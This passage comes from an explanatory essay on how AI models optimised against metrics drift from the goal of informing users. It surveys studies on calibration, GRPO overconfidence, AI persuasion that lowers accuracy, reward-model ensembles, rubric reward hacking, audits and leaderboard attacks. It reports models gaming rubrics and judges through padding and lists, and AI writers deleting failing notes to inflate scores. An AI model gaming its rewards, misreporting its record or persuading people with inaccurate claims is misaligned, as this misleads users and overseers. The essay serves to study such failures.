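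A good score can also follow from poor reasoning. In one example from Afifi and colleagues, the model had to predict in June 2026 whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. It found almost no current information, and its notes described the 2024 American election as upcoming. It gave the meeting a 20% chance, no meeting took place, and it received an excellent Brier score of 0.04. Such luck averages out over many questions, but the score doesn't depend on the explanation, which a user might rely on as much as the probability.

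*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates two reasons calibration can improve. In the paper, an agent was trained to state how confident it was of success at each step of a household task in a simulated environment. Its average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, depending on the reward, while the actual success rate was 5.7%. Much of the improvement in calibration and Brier score therefore came from the agent learning that it usually fails. But the agent also got better at telling which attempts were promising. Among the 10% of early steps where it was most confident, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

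The training procedure can undo a proper score's guarantee. The popular algorithm GRPO has a model forecast the same question several times, subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and there are two attempts, one forecasting 90% and the other 100%. The overconfident attempt scores 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it doesn't, so it does worse on average. But dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size, so training favours the overconfident attempt because it scores better nine times out of ten.

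*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that GRPO made models highly overconfident, while two other algorithms left them well calibrated. It identified the cause as GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards within each group. In Turtel and colleagues' experiments, 39.3% of forecasts from standard GRPO were below 10% or above 90%, and removing the division cut this to 7.9%. Ye and colleagues found that the division worsened forecasts on two proper scores but had no significant effect on accuracy (how often the favoured outcome was right), so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the damage.

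With the division removed, proper scores survived optimization in these experiments, since training on them improved forecasts of events the models hadn't seen. Chandak and colleagues' model also became better calibrated on tests of general knowledge and science, without being trained on those tests.

### Scoring what users believe

All these scores measure the model, but the goal is for users to have better beliefs. Evaluators can score users the same way by asking them how likely they think a claim is to be true before and after they use a tool. Someone who moves from 30% to 80% on a true claim improves their Brier score from 0.49 to 0.04. If a chatbot assures a user that their false belief is right, the user may give it five stars, but their Brier score won't improve and will probably get worse. The gain in accuracy is much closer to the goal than approval is.

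A developer can still raise the gain without informing people very well. If evaluators always ask the same twenty questions about vaccines, the developer can have every conversation about vaccines cover those twenty facts, much as the contractors in Texarkana taught the answers to the school test. Users would do well on the test but learn little else. Asking questions on related topics, as Forethought suggests, would make this harder.

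A tool can also persuade people of the right answer without giving them good reasons. On settled questions, each answer is marked either true or false, so a tool that knows the tested answers scores best by making users certain of them. This would do harm on other subjects if the tool were right only 80% of the time there. Users who became certain of whatever it told them would have an average Brier score of 0.20, which is worse than the 0.16 they would get by giving its claims an 80% chance. An evaluation could detect this overconfidence only if it included questions that the tool gets wrong.

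### Optimizing for changed minds

The closest large experiment optimized for changes in political attitudes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk with one of 19 language models about political issues, 707 in all. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the model tried to move them towards a position the researchers had assigned. The researchers then used another model to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

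Additional training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changing the prompt raised it by as much as 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In one method, similar to best-of-n, a reward model predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind, and the system sent the reply with the highest prediction. In another, the model learned to imitate very persuasive earlier conversations.

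| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 points, not significant | +4.9 points |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

The most persuasive prompt told models to provide plenty of facts and evidence. With this prompt, 62% of the claims made by the newer GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness correlated with the number of claims, and the errors seem to be a by-product of making more claims.

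The target in these experiments was agreement with an assigned position, whether or not the position was right. They show that optimizing for attitude change can make a tool's claims less accurate. This result may not extend to optimizing for true beliefs, because a score based on an answer key would penalize a tool for moving people towards a tested falsehood. However, a tool that led people to a correct conclusion with false evidence would score as well as one that used sound evidence. Evaluators could fix much of this problem by checking the tool's claims as well as the users' answers.

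They would also need to test people again later. A month after one of the experiments, only 36 to 42% of the original change in attitudes remained. If changes in factual beliefs fade as quickly, a test given right after a conversation would show more than twice the lasting gain.

### Questions without an answer key

More basically, many questions can't be scored at all. Chandak and colleagues used language models to write about 745,000 candidate questions from news articles and kept 7%. They rejected most of the others because the article didn't clearly settle the answer, the wording gave the answer away, or the answer was of the wrong type. Most of the remaining answers were one to three words long, usually a name or a place. They left out long-form forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. In Afifi and colleagues' training set, 40% of the questions were about politics and 34% were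 about cryptocurrency and finance, and all had to resolve within 90 days of the forecast.

People also need help with other kinds of questions, such as whether a philosophical argument holds up or whether to move an elderly parent into a care home. The first is the kind of conceptual work that worries Forethought most, where nobody has a reliable answer to check against. The second can be partly scored. A tool can estimate the cost of care and the risk of a fall at home, and training on outcomes could well improve those estimates. But no later event will show how much weight the family should have given the parent's independence.

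Good habits learned on questions that can be scored might carry over to questions that can't. Chandak and colleagues found improved calibration on tests of knowledge and science, which is encouraging, but they could measure the improvement only because those tests also have answer keys. Without an answer key, evaluators tend to rely on users' approval.

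## Combining several metrics

All the metrics described so far have weaknesses. For instance, users' ratings reward flattery, and a calibration score can reward uninformative forecasts. A developer might hope to offset their weaknesses by using several at once. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recommend a "slate" of metrics partly for this reason. They quote Likierman, who argued in a 2009 Harvard Business Review article that "it's a lot harder to game several of them at once". One of Likierman's examples is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses only on billable hours and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring.

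How well a set of metrics resists gaming depends on whether the same tricks work on all of them, and on the rule for combining them. If a law firm bases pay on mentoring as well as billed hours, padding hours earns a lawyer less than it would if only hours counted, because it doesn't make her a better mentor. But a confident tone might raise a chatbot's ratings for helpfulness, honesty and clarity all at once.

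### What each rule rewards

Suppose a company has three versions of a chatbot and scores each from 0 to 100 on three metrics.

| Version | Accuracy | Calibration | User rating | Average | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 | 99 | 73 | 50 |
| B | 71 | 70 | 69 | 70 | 69 |
| C | 88 | 62 | 63 | 71 | 62 |

Version A has the highest average because of its user rating. Version B has the highest minimum score. If the company requires at least 60 on every metric and then compares averages, it will choose version C.

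Weighted averages are common. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* explains that social media recommenders usually combine clicks, comments and watch time in one formula, weighting each by how strongly it is thought to signal value. Platforms can add predicted survey answers to the same formula. In an average, a gain on one metric makes up for a loss on another, so developers do best by working on whichever metric raises the average most for the least effort, which may be the one that is easiest to game.

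If only the worst score counts, version A gains nothing from pleasing users more until its calibration improves. This stops a developer from winning by gaming one metric. But the lowest score then decides the result, and it may be low only because its metric is badly designed or uses a harsher scale.

Minimum standards encourage developers to stop improving once they meet them, and can damage whatever has no standard. Thomas and Uminsky report that after the English health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free up staff, or made patients wait outside in queues of ambulances. According to official figures, hospitals saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had waited less than that.

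A veto blocks a release because of one bad result, however good the others are. It suits failures that good results elsewhere should not excuse, such as inventing sources. The drawback is false alarms. If ten independent tests each wrongly fail 5% of good systems, together they will block about 40% of them, and the company will be tempted to overrule the tests.

A counter-metric targets one known exploit. For example, a developer who knows that raters favour long answers can pair their ratings with a measure of length and subtract points for padding.

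### How much averaging can remove

Averaging reduces errors that differ between metrics. Suppose each of k metrics equals the goal plus an error, all the errors have the same variance, σ², and any two of them have a correlation of r. The variance of the average error is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ², divided by k²:

[kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²] / k² = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

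If the errors are independent (r = 0), averaging four metrics cuts the error variance to a quarter of a single metric's. If r is 0.5, averaging four metrics cuts it only to 0.625 of a single metric's, and averaging ten cuts it to 0.55. Averaging can't remove the half of each error's variance that all the metrics share, so no number of them gets it below 0.5, which two metrics with independent errors would reach.

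The effect on the answers can be modest. In the earlier example with normal errors, the highest-scoring of 10,000 answers had an expected quality of about 2.7. Averaging four metrics with r = 0.5 raises this to 3.0, and adding more metrics can't raise it above about 3.1. With a perfect metric, it would be 3.9.

A developer should look for metrics that go wrong for different reasons. A thumbs-up, a star rating and a survey about trust all depend on the same user's impression, so their errors are probably highly correlated. Checking the answer's sources has different weaknesses. Asking at different times may also help. Thomas and Uminsky mention that SoftBank measured performance over three time horizons to make its metrics harder to game.

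The formula applies to a fixed set of answers, but an optimizer changes the answers. Suppose a chatbot hardly ever quotes an invented expert, but doing so adds two points to every metric in the portfolio. Such answers are too rare to affect the measured correlation much, so the metrics' errors might look almost independent. Yet each of these answers gains two points on the portfolio's average, so training will make them more common. An estimate of r made before optimization can therefore be much too low for the optimized model's answers.

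### Making the honest route cheaper

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom study a similar problem in employment, where workers divide their attention between several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' scores on tests of basic skills, the teachers may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

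In another example, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without those qualities, the best contract of the kind they study pays a fixed wage, with no bonus for speed. Any bonus would lead the contractor to put all their attention into speed. The proof assumes that the two tasks compete fully for attention and that the contractor will do some work without a bonus. If doing one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task is more worthwhile.

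An employer can therefore encourage an unmeasured task by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. In the earlier example of a 200-word answer, a developer with no way to score the caveats could still protect them by optimizing less strongly for explanation. Adding more metrics for explanation would not protect the caveats.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when a scoring rule can make people improve instead of gaming it. In its classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 units to the test score and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score, while an hour of studying adds 2 to each. Studying is slower for raising either score alone, but matching an hour of it on both scores takes 80 minutes, 40 of cheating and 40 of copying. With the right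 weights on the test and the homework, the teacher can therefore make studying the student's best choice.

The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. Suppose its developer can raise the user rating by one point with either one day's work on making its tone more confident or three days' work on improving its sourcing. If the user rating is the only metric, the developer will work on tone. The table shows the effect of adding a second metric and taking a weighted average, assuming that better sourcing raises both metrics equally.

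| Second metric | Its weight | Days per point from sourcing | Days per point from tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 | 1 |
| Survey asking whether the answer seemed trustworthy | 50% | 3 | 1 |
| Check that cited pages support the claims | 50% | 3 | 2 |
| Check that cited pages support the claims | 75% | 3 | 4 |

The survey doesn't help, because a confident tone raises its score as easily as the user rating. The citation check makes it harder to raise the combined score through tone, but the developer will improve sourcing instead only if the check has more than two thirds of the weight.

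The developer might also game the check by padding answers with trivial claims that are easy to source. Suppose padding raises the check by one point a day. Then a third of a day on tone and a third of a day on padding would raise both metrics as much as a full day on sourcing. The developer could use the remaining third of the day to raise them further, so sourcing would not be the best option under any choice of weights, or even if only the worst score counted. If padding took more than two days to raise the check by a point, the right weights could make sourcing the best option again.

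Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in their model, if any rule that rewards higher scores can produce the desired effort, however elaborate the rule, a weighted sum can too. But the evaluator has to know how much effort each kind of gaming takes, and the developer of a new chatbot usually doesn't know every trick the chatbot might learn in training.

### Tests with several reward models

When nobody knows which metric will fail, the rule for combining the metrics can matter more. In 2023, two research groups tested this with ensembles, in which several reward models score the same answer.

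Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with five proxy reward models instead of one. All five were trained on the same data and differed only in random details of their training. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

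For example, suppose one answer gets a score of 6 from all five models, while another gets 5 from four of them and 14 from the fifth. The second answer has the higher mean, 6.8, perhaps because it exploits a flaw in the fifth model. Comparing the lowest scores instead favors the first answer, 6 to 5. A variance penalty also favors the first answer, because its five scores are identical.

With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model. When the researchers made 25% of the training labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among human raters, the improvement reached about 75%. The mean still led to overoptimization with these noisy labels, but the two cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, those two rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed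 a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the gold score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They used human preference data and also varied the reward models' pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from general text. On a summarization task, they used reward models to pick the best of many candidate summaries, then measured how often a larger reward model preferred that pick to an ordinary summary. It did so 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the pick, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that did not. The rule for combining scores made little difference, and the mean was usually at or near the top.

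Even in the most varied ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. When the researchers trained a chatbot to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%. Lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data, so a developer who examined the data would have had no warning. Models trained to summarize well wrote summaries twice as long and copied more of the source text. When the goal was factual consistency with the source, the summaries became shorter and left out more numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these changes, so using the lowest score did not prevent them.

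The two studies differ partly because they measured success differently. Coste and colleagues used one gold model both to label the training data and to judge the results, so anything the gold model wrongly scored highly counted as quality. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for strange recurring patterns in the outputs themselves. They also found that a separate language model, not trained on the preference data, detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did.

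These experiments used small models that are now old. Later research, which *UMM-RM* (2025) summarizes, reduced the compute that ensembles need by sharing parts of the models or averaging their parameters. But Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that sharing may also make the models' errors more alike.

### Rubrics as portfolios

Many developers now use rubrics to train models on questions without an answer key. A rubric is a prompt-specific list of criteria, such as "mentions that the drug is unsafe in pregnancy". A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. The reward is therefore a weighted average of many small metrics, usually all judged by the same model.

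In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. A sample of the rubrics had about 26 criteria per prompt. They checked the training judge against three stronger models from different companies. With a weak judge and medical questions, all three rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. For example, the weak judge often gave full credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements. Since the same judge graded every criterion, the model could exploit this error throughout the rubric.

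A stronger training judge kept the share of wrongly credited criteria at 15 to 21%, but the rubric was still a poor guide to quality. The three outside judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

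The 26 metrics probably failed together because nearly all of them rewarded answers for saying more. In the rubric, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Longer answers met more criteria but also contained more false claims.

Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether changing the weights would solve the problem, and human readers might value completeness more than the outside judges did. But the result is a serious warning for anyone building an epistemic metric from a long list of desirable features.

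In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a trick aimed at one criterion wouldn't always raise the reward. They trained models on medical and science rubrics, then scored the models' answers on separate benchmarks with both the training judge and a stronger one. Without dropout, the training judge's score on the medical benchmark rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% and then fell.

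Dropout, which ignored about half the criteria, raised the stronger judge's scores for the largest model late in training by 2 points on the medical benchmark and 7 on the science benchmark. Peak scores hardly changed. Dropout mainly slowed the later decline, so a developer who could stop training at the peak would gain little from it.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward a tidy layout and training independently ignores each one half the time, a tidy layout still earns something seven times in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar requirements and dropped the criteria in each group together, which further improved the stronger judge's score. This grouping could still miss criteria that have different requirements but reward the same trick. For example, a criterion for more detail and a criterion for more evidence might both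 reward padding.

Other recent methods rewrite the criteria during training, though *EvoRS* (2026) points out that they generally leave the rule for combining scores unchanged.

### Pairing a metric with a counter-metric

If a metric always leads to the same kind of gaming, a developer can measure the gaming directly. Forethought suggests this for a tool that would track how reliable public figures' statements are. People could protect their scores by saying only boring, safe things, or by deleting statements that turned out to be wrong. Forethought's "best guess" is to add counter-metrics that track who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. Counting deletions would also expose AI writers on X that improve their hit rates by removing notes that are about to fail.

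The factual summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment would need a counter-metric for how much information they convey. Scoring both accuracy and information would reward vague summaries less. But each counter-metric is also a proxy that can be gamed. A commentator could earn points for interestingness by making sensational claims too vague to disprove.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) partly automates the search for exploits. The method trains a system on a flawed reward, then collects preferences between that system's behaviour and that of a trusted reference system. Where the reward ranks the two wrongly, the method learns a correction, mostly by lowering the reward for the worse behaviour. It then retrains the system and repeats the process. On simulated control tasks designed to provoke reward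 hacking, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a new reward from scratch.

The method depends on comparisons that correctly identify the better behaviour. This is a reasonable assumption when a simulated car blocks a motorway ramp, but less so when a chatbot gives a persuasive wrong answer. Counter-metrics work best against exploits that people recognise when they see them, such as padding and deleted claims, and are much weaker against errors that both users and evaluators miss.

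### When the portfolio becomes one decision

Thomas and Uminsky advise against combining several metrics into a single score. But a company has to decide whether to release a model, and most training methods need a single reward. Any fixed rule that turns several scores into one decision is a single metric, and developers can optimize for it like any other. Skalse and colleagues' impossibility result applies to this combined metric too.

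The objection is correct, but a combined metric can still be a much better proxy than any of its parts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that hacking often arises because developers compress complex objectives into one number, and that richer signals leave fewer loopholes. Combining scores helps when together they measure more of the goal. Several versions of the same user rating add very little, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, when several favourable signals failed together.

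Different users can make different decisions from the same published metrics. If a leaderboard shows accuracy, calibration and user ratings separately, a hospital can reject version A for its poor calibration while someone looking for a friendly writing partner chooses it. A portfolio can therefore be useful for measurement even when no single weighting of its metrics would be a safe target for optimization. However, a portfolio is more complex than a single score. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, lists simplicity among the properties that metrics generally benefit from, and many users will look only at an overall rank.

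Publishing more metrics also gives companies more results to advertise selectively. If ten equally good chatbots compete on 20 metrics, each will come first on two of them on average, by luck. Someone still has to decide which results matter. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) argues that including every possible metric in an assessment of an AI system doesn't remove the need to justify the choice. A company can make that choice harder to manipulate by publishing its minimum standards and vetoes before it sees the scores.

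## Audit metrics kept out of training

Publishing standards in advance stops a company from picking a flattering result afterwards, but the company can still train its chatbot to meet them. A held-out audit metric is one that developers never train on and use only to check whether their training metric still tracks the goal. For example, a company might train a chatbot on user ratings and test every few months whether a sample of users know more after using it.

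### Rejecting failures and training to pass

Suppose 10% of a company's ideas for training a chatbot produce a good one, meaning one that leaves users better informed. The company has a test that 90% of good chatbots and 10% of bad ones pass. Out of 1,000 chatbots, 100 are good, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 bad ones, 90 pass too. If the company picks ideas at random and throws away every chatbot that fails, the first one to pass has a 50% chance of being good.

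Now suppose the company adds the test score to the training reward, so that nearly every chatbot passes. A bad chatbot may need only a small change to pass, such as sounding more cautious on the kind of question the test asks. Training will usually produce that change before the much larger one needed to make the chatbot good. The share of good chatbots then stays near 10%, and passing the test is almost no evidence that a chatbot is good.

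Rejecting chatbots that fail a test and training chatbots to pass it both favour chatbots that pass. But rejection only selects among chatbots that the company would have produced anyway, so the test's error rates stay the same. Training produces different chatbots, and the test may be much less accurate on those.

Rejection still needs a test that separates good chatbots from bad ones, and enough good candidates. A pass multiplies the odds that a chatbot is good by the likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate of good chatbots divided by the pass rate of bad ones. In the example the ratio is 9, which turns odds of 1:9 into even odds. If only 1% of chatbots are good, and good ones are only twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the odds from 1:99 to 2:99, or about a 2% chance of being good. Passing seven such tests would raise the chance to 56% if their errors were independent, but similar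 tests rarely have independent errors.

### When training on the test is better

Training on the test may raise the share of good chatbots, but the argument against such training assumes that the share stays the same. Suppose training raises the share from 10% to 30% and cuts the test's likelihood ratio from 9 to 3. A chatbot that passes then has a 56% chance of being good, compared with 50% if the company uses the test only to reject chatbots. If training makes every chatbot pass, the company still does better than with rejection alone as long as more than half of the chatbots are now good.

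Training on a metric is most likely to bring real improvement when the metric measures something very close to what developers want, or when they use it early in training, before the model is capable enough to fake the result. Training a model to correct false premises in users' questions probably makes it better at correcting them. Training it to say that it is honest is much less promising, because a dishonest model can easily learn to say so. A developer with several metrics should therefore train on those that are hard to fake and keep some of the others for audits.

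A company's chatbots also tend to be good or bad together, since the same people build them with similar data and methods. In the extreme case, either all of them are good or none is, with a 10% chance that all are. If the first chatbot passes, the chance that it is good rises to 50%, as before. If the first fails and the second passes, the results cancel out and the chance is back to 10%. If two fail before the third passes, the chance is 1.2%. An audit report should therefore list every candidate the company tested, including those that failed.

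A company can also learn from failed audits which of its training ideas to drop, which may be more useful than rejecting a single chatbot. But once audit results influence what the company builds next, the audit is no longer entirely separate from development.

### How an audit leaks

When developers choose the candidate with the best audit score, that score overstates the candidate's quality, just as it does when they choose among private variants on Chatbot Arena. If 100 equally good candidates are audited and their errors are independent, the best score will be about 2.5 standard errors too high on average. For chatbots that get 80% of questions right, the score on a 400-question audit has a standard error of two percentage points, so the winner would score about 85%. Its expected score on new questions would still be 80%.

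If the company fixes its candidates in advance, this exaggeration grows slowly, reaching only about 3.9 standard errors with 10,000 candidates. It can grow much faster if each result influences the next attempt. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on the kind of leaderboard used by Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle uses one part of a hidden test set for a public leaderboard during the contest and the rest for the final ranking.

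The attacker submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the sets that happen to score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, ran a version that also reverses any set that scores below 50%. With 1,000 questions, each set is then about 1.3 points better than chance on average, and the vote combines these small advantages. Within 1,000 submissions, the attacker's public score rose from 50% to 80%. On any other questions, the attacker would still score 50%.

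With k submissions and n questions, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n) if each submission depends on earlier results, but only to √((log k)/n) if the developer fixes all submissions in advance.

Analysts can make the same mistake by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst trying to predict a yes-or-no label from 10,000 variables that were pure noise. The analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training data and a held-out set, and combined the 500 strongest. Because the analyst had used the held-out set to choose the variables, the resulting model scored over 63% on that set, though its true accuracy was 50%.

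A product team does much the same if it checks the audit after every change and keeps the changes that raise the score.

### Limiting what each look reveals

Since the leak comes from feedback, auditors can reduce it by revealing less. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm for this, called Thresholdout, which compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the difference is below a threshold with random noise added, Thresholdout returns the training score, so the developer learns only that the two roughly agree. If the difference is larger, it returns the held-out score, also with noise added. Once it has returned a fixed number of these held-out scores, it stops answering.

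Suppose the threshold is four points and a chatbot gets 90% of the training questions right. If it also gets 88% of the held-out questions right, Thresholdout will normally return 90%. If it gets only 78% of them right, Thresholdout will normally return a figure close to 78%, and the budget shrinks.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of times the developer overfits grows more slowly than the square of that size. In their experiment with pure noise, Thresholdout prevented the false discovery, although they used looser settings than their proof requires. When they added 20 variables that carried some information, the analyst still found a useful model.

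The proof still holds if the first score comes from something other than training data. A developer could submit a prediction of the audit score, and Thresholdout would reveal the real score only if the prediction was badly wrong. This would suit an audit that measures something different from the training metric, such as what users believe.

Blum and Hardt's leaderboard algorithm, the Ladder, shows a team its best score so far and updates it only when a new submission beats it by a set margin. If the margin is one point and a team's best score is 80%, a submission that scores 80.6% gets the reply "80%", while one that scores 82.3% gets the rounded score, "82%". A team can't build on small lucky gains because it never learns about them. With a suitable margin, the leaderboard's error after k submissions on n test examples is at most roughly proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so even a huge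 number of submissions adds little error.

The Ladder's disadvantage is low precision. Zheng estimates that it needs about 1,000 questions to be accurate to within ten points, and about a million to be accurate to within one. This may matter less in practice than those estimates suggest. When Blum and Hardt applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest, it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own method.

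Zheng points out that someone can defeat the Ladder by opening a new account for every submission, because a new account has no earlier score to beat. Teams within a company could cause the same problem by getting separate feedback and sharing it. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can overfit severely when the test is small, which is a concern for any audit that relies on a few hundred human participants.

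Auditors could also return only a pass or a fail. Dwork and colleagues analyse a method of this kind, SparseValidate, which gives yes-or-no answers and stops after a fixed number of failures. Even a pass-or-fail result leaks a little information, though. If each bad chatbot has an independent 1% chance of passing by luck, a company that submits 20 has an 18% chance that at least one passes.

### What happened to heavily reused tests

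Researchers have reused ordinary test sets for years without these protections, with surprisingly little overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final rankings in 120 Kaggle competitions and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". A later review, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), also found that public and private scores generally move together during a competition, though both vary considerably.

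ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, is a harder case because tens of thousands of papers have used it. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) describes how other researchers followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another image benchmark. Well-known models had error rates as much as 10 to 15% higher on the new images. The new images were probably just harder, since models older than ImageNet also did worse on them, and those models could not have adapted to its test set. Models that did better on the old tests also generally did better on the new ones, so the old tests were still useful for comparing models.

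Researchers have offered several compatible explanations. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who only check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are unknowingly using something like the Ladder. These people ignore the small differences that an attacker would exploit.

Another explanation is that the models resemble each other. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, but the figure would have been 62% if their errors had been independent. When models make the same mistakes, an unusually easy set of images helps all of them, so luck has less effect on which one scores best.

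Even without this similarity, a large test can accurately score many models if researchers choose the models in advance. Mania and colleagues calculate that, with 50,000 images, there is a 95% chance that about 257,000 models with a typical accuracy of 75.6% would all score within one percentage point of their true accuracy. Accounting for the similarity roughly quadruples the number of models.

Arora and Zhang's explanation is that researchers can describe a successful model very briefly. They imagine an expert who knows everything about the field up to the day the test set was created and nothing since. They estimate that this expert could reproduce ResNet-152, a well-known ImageNet model, from instructions of 426 to 1,032 bits. Instructions that short can't contain much information about 50,000 test images. The model's measured error was 4.5%, and Arora and Zhang calculate that its true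 error was at most 7.4% to 9.5%, depending on how they count the bits.

Small tests are less reliable. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed large collections of experiments in which researchers had tuned a model's settings by its score on validation data kept out of training. In about 60% of the runs where tuning had found at least some improvement on new data, it never replaced better settings with worse ones. In about 10%, the final settings did worse on new data than the default or the first ones tried. The problem was greater with small datasets.

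Most of this history concerns models much smaller than today's chatbots. Language models learn from vast amounts of text, which may include the test itself. If it does, Arora and Zhang's explanation no longer applies. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025), by a group from Kaggle, argues that such leaks are now a bigger problem than overfitting. Every major language model the group had tested contained detailed information about the contents of standard Kaggle test sets.

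Sculley and colleagues recommend treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model. By that standard, an evaluator who sends audit questions to a chatbot on its developer's servers has leaked them. An audit of users' beliefs is less likely to leak, because evaluators can put the questions to users instead of the chatbot, after the conversation ends.

### Flaws that a new sample repeats

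The studies of reused tests mainly checked whether scores reflected luck with a particular set of questions. Using new questions, like collecting new votes on Chatbot Arena, corrects for that luck but not for a flaw in how the audit marks answers, such as giving undeserved points for a confident tone.

The ImageNet replications couldn't have detected such a flaw, because they deliberately copied the original method. Thresholdout and the Ladder have the same limitation. They keep the reported score close to what a model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions, but that score may be a poor measure of how well the model informs its users.

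An audit with a systematic flaw can still be useful if the trained metric doesn't share the flaw. Take the earlier model with normal errors, M = G + E, and add an audit metric, A = G + F, whose error F is also standard normal and independent of G. Let r be the correlation between E and F. If a company picks the answer with the highest M, and that score is m, the expected value of G is still m/2, and the expected value of A is (1 + r)m/2. The table applies this to the best of 10,000 answers.

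| Correlation between errors | Trained metric | Audit metric | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The audit is right on average if its errors are independent of the trained metric's, even though it is no more accurate than that metric. If the two metrics share all their errors, the audit gives the same exaggerated score. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o was probably closer to the second case, since it measured much the same kind of approval that the company had added to training.

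The audit also becomes less accurate if the company uses it to choose answers. If the errors are independent and the company picks the answer with the best average of the two metrics, the expected goal rises from 2.7 to 3.1, but the expected audit score rises to 4.7, well above the answer's actual quality.

An audit of a tool trained on user ratings should therefore rely on something other than users' impressions, such as a test of what they believe a month later or an expert check of the tool's claims. If 97% of all Community Notes were accurate, an expert check of 300 randomly chosen notes would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a fall to 90%, but not to 96%.

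### Hidden tests for programming agents

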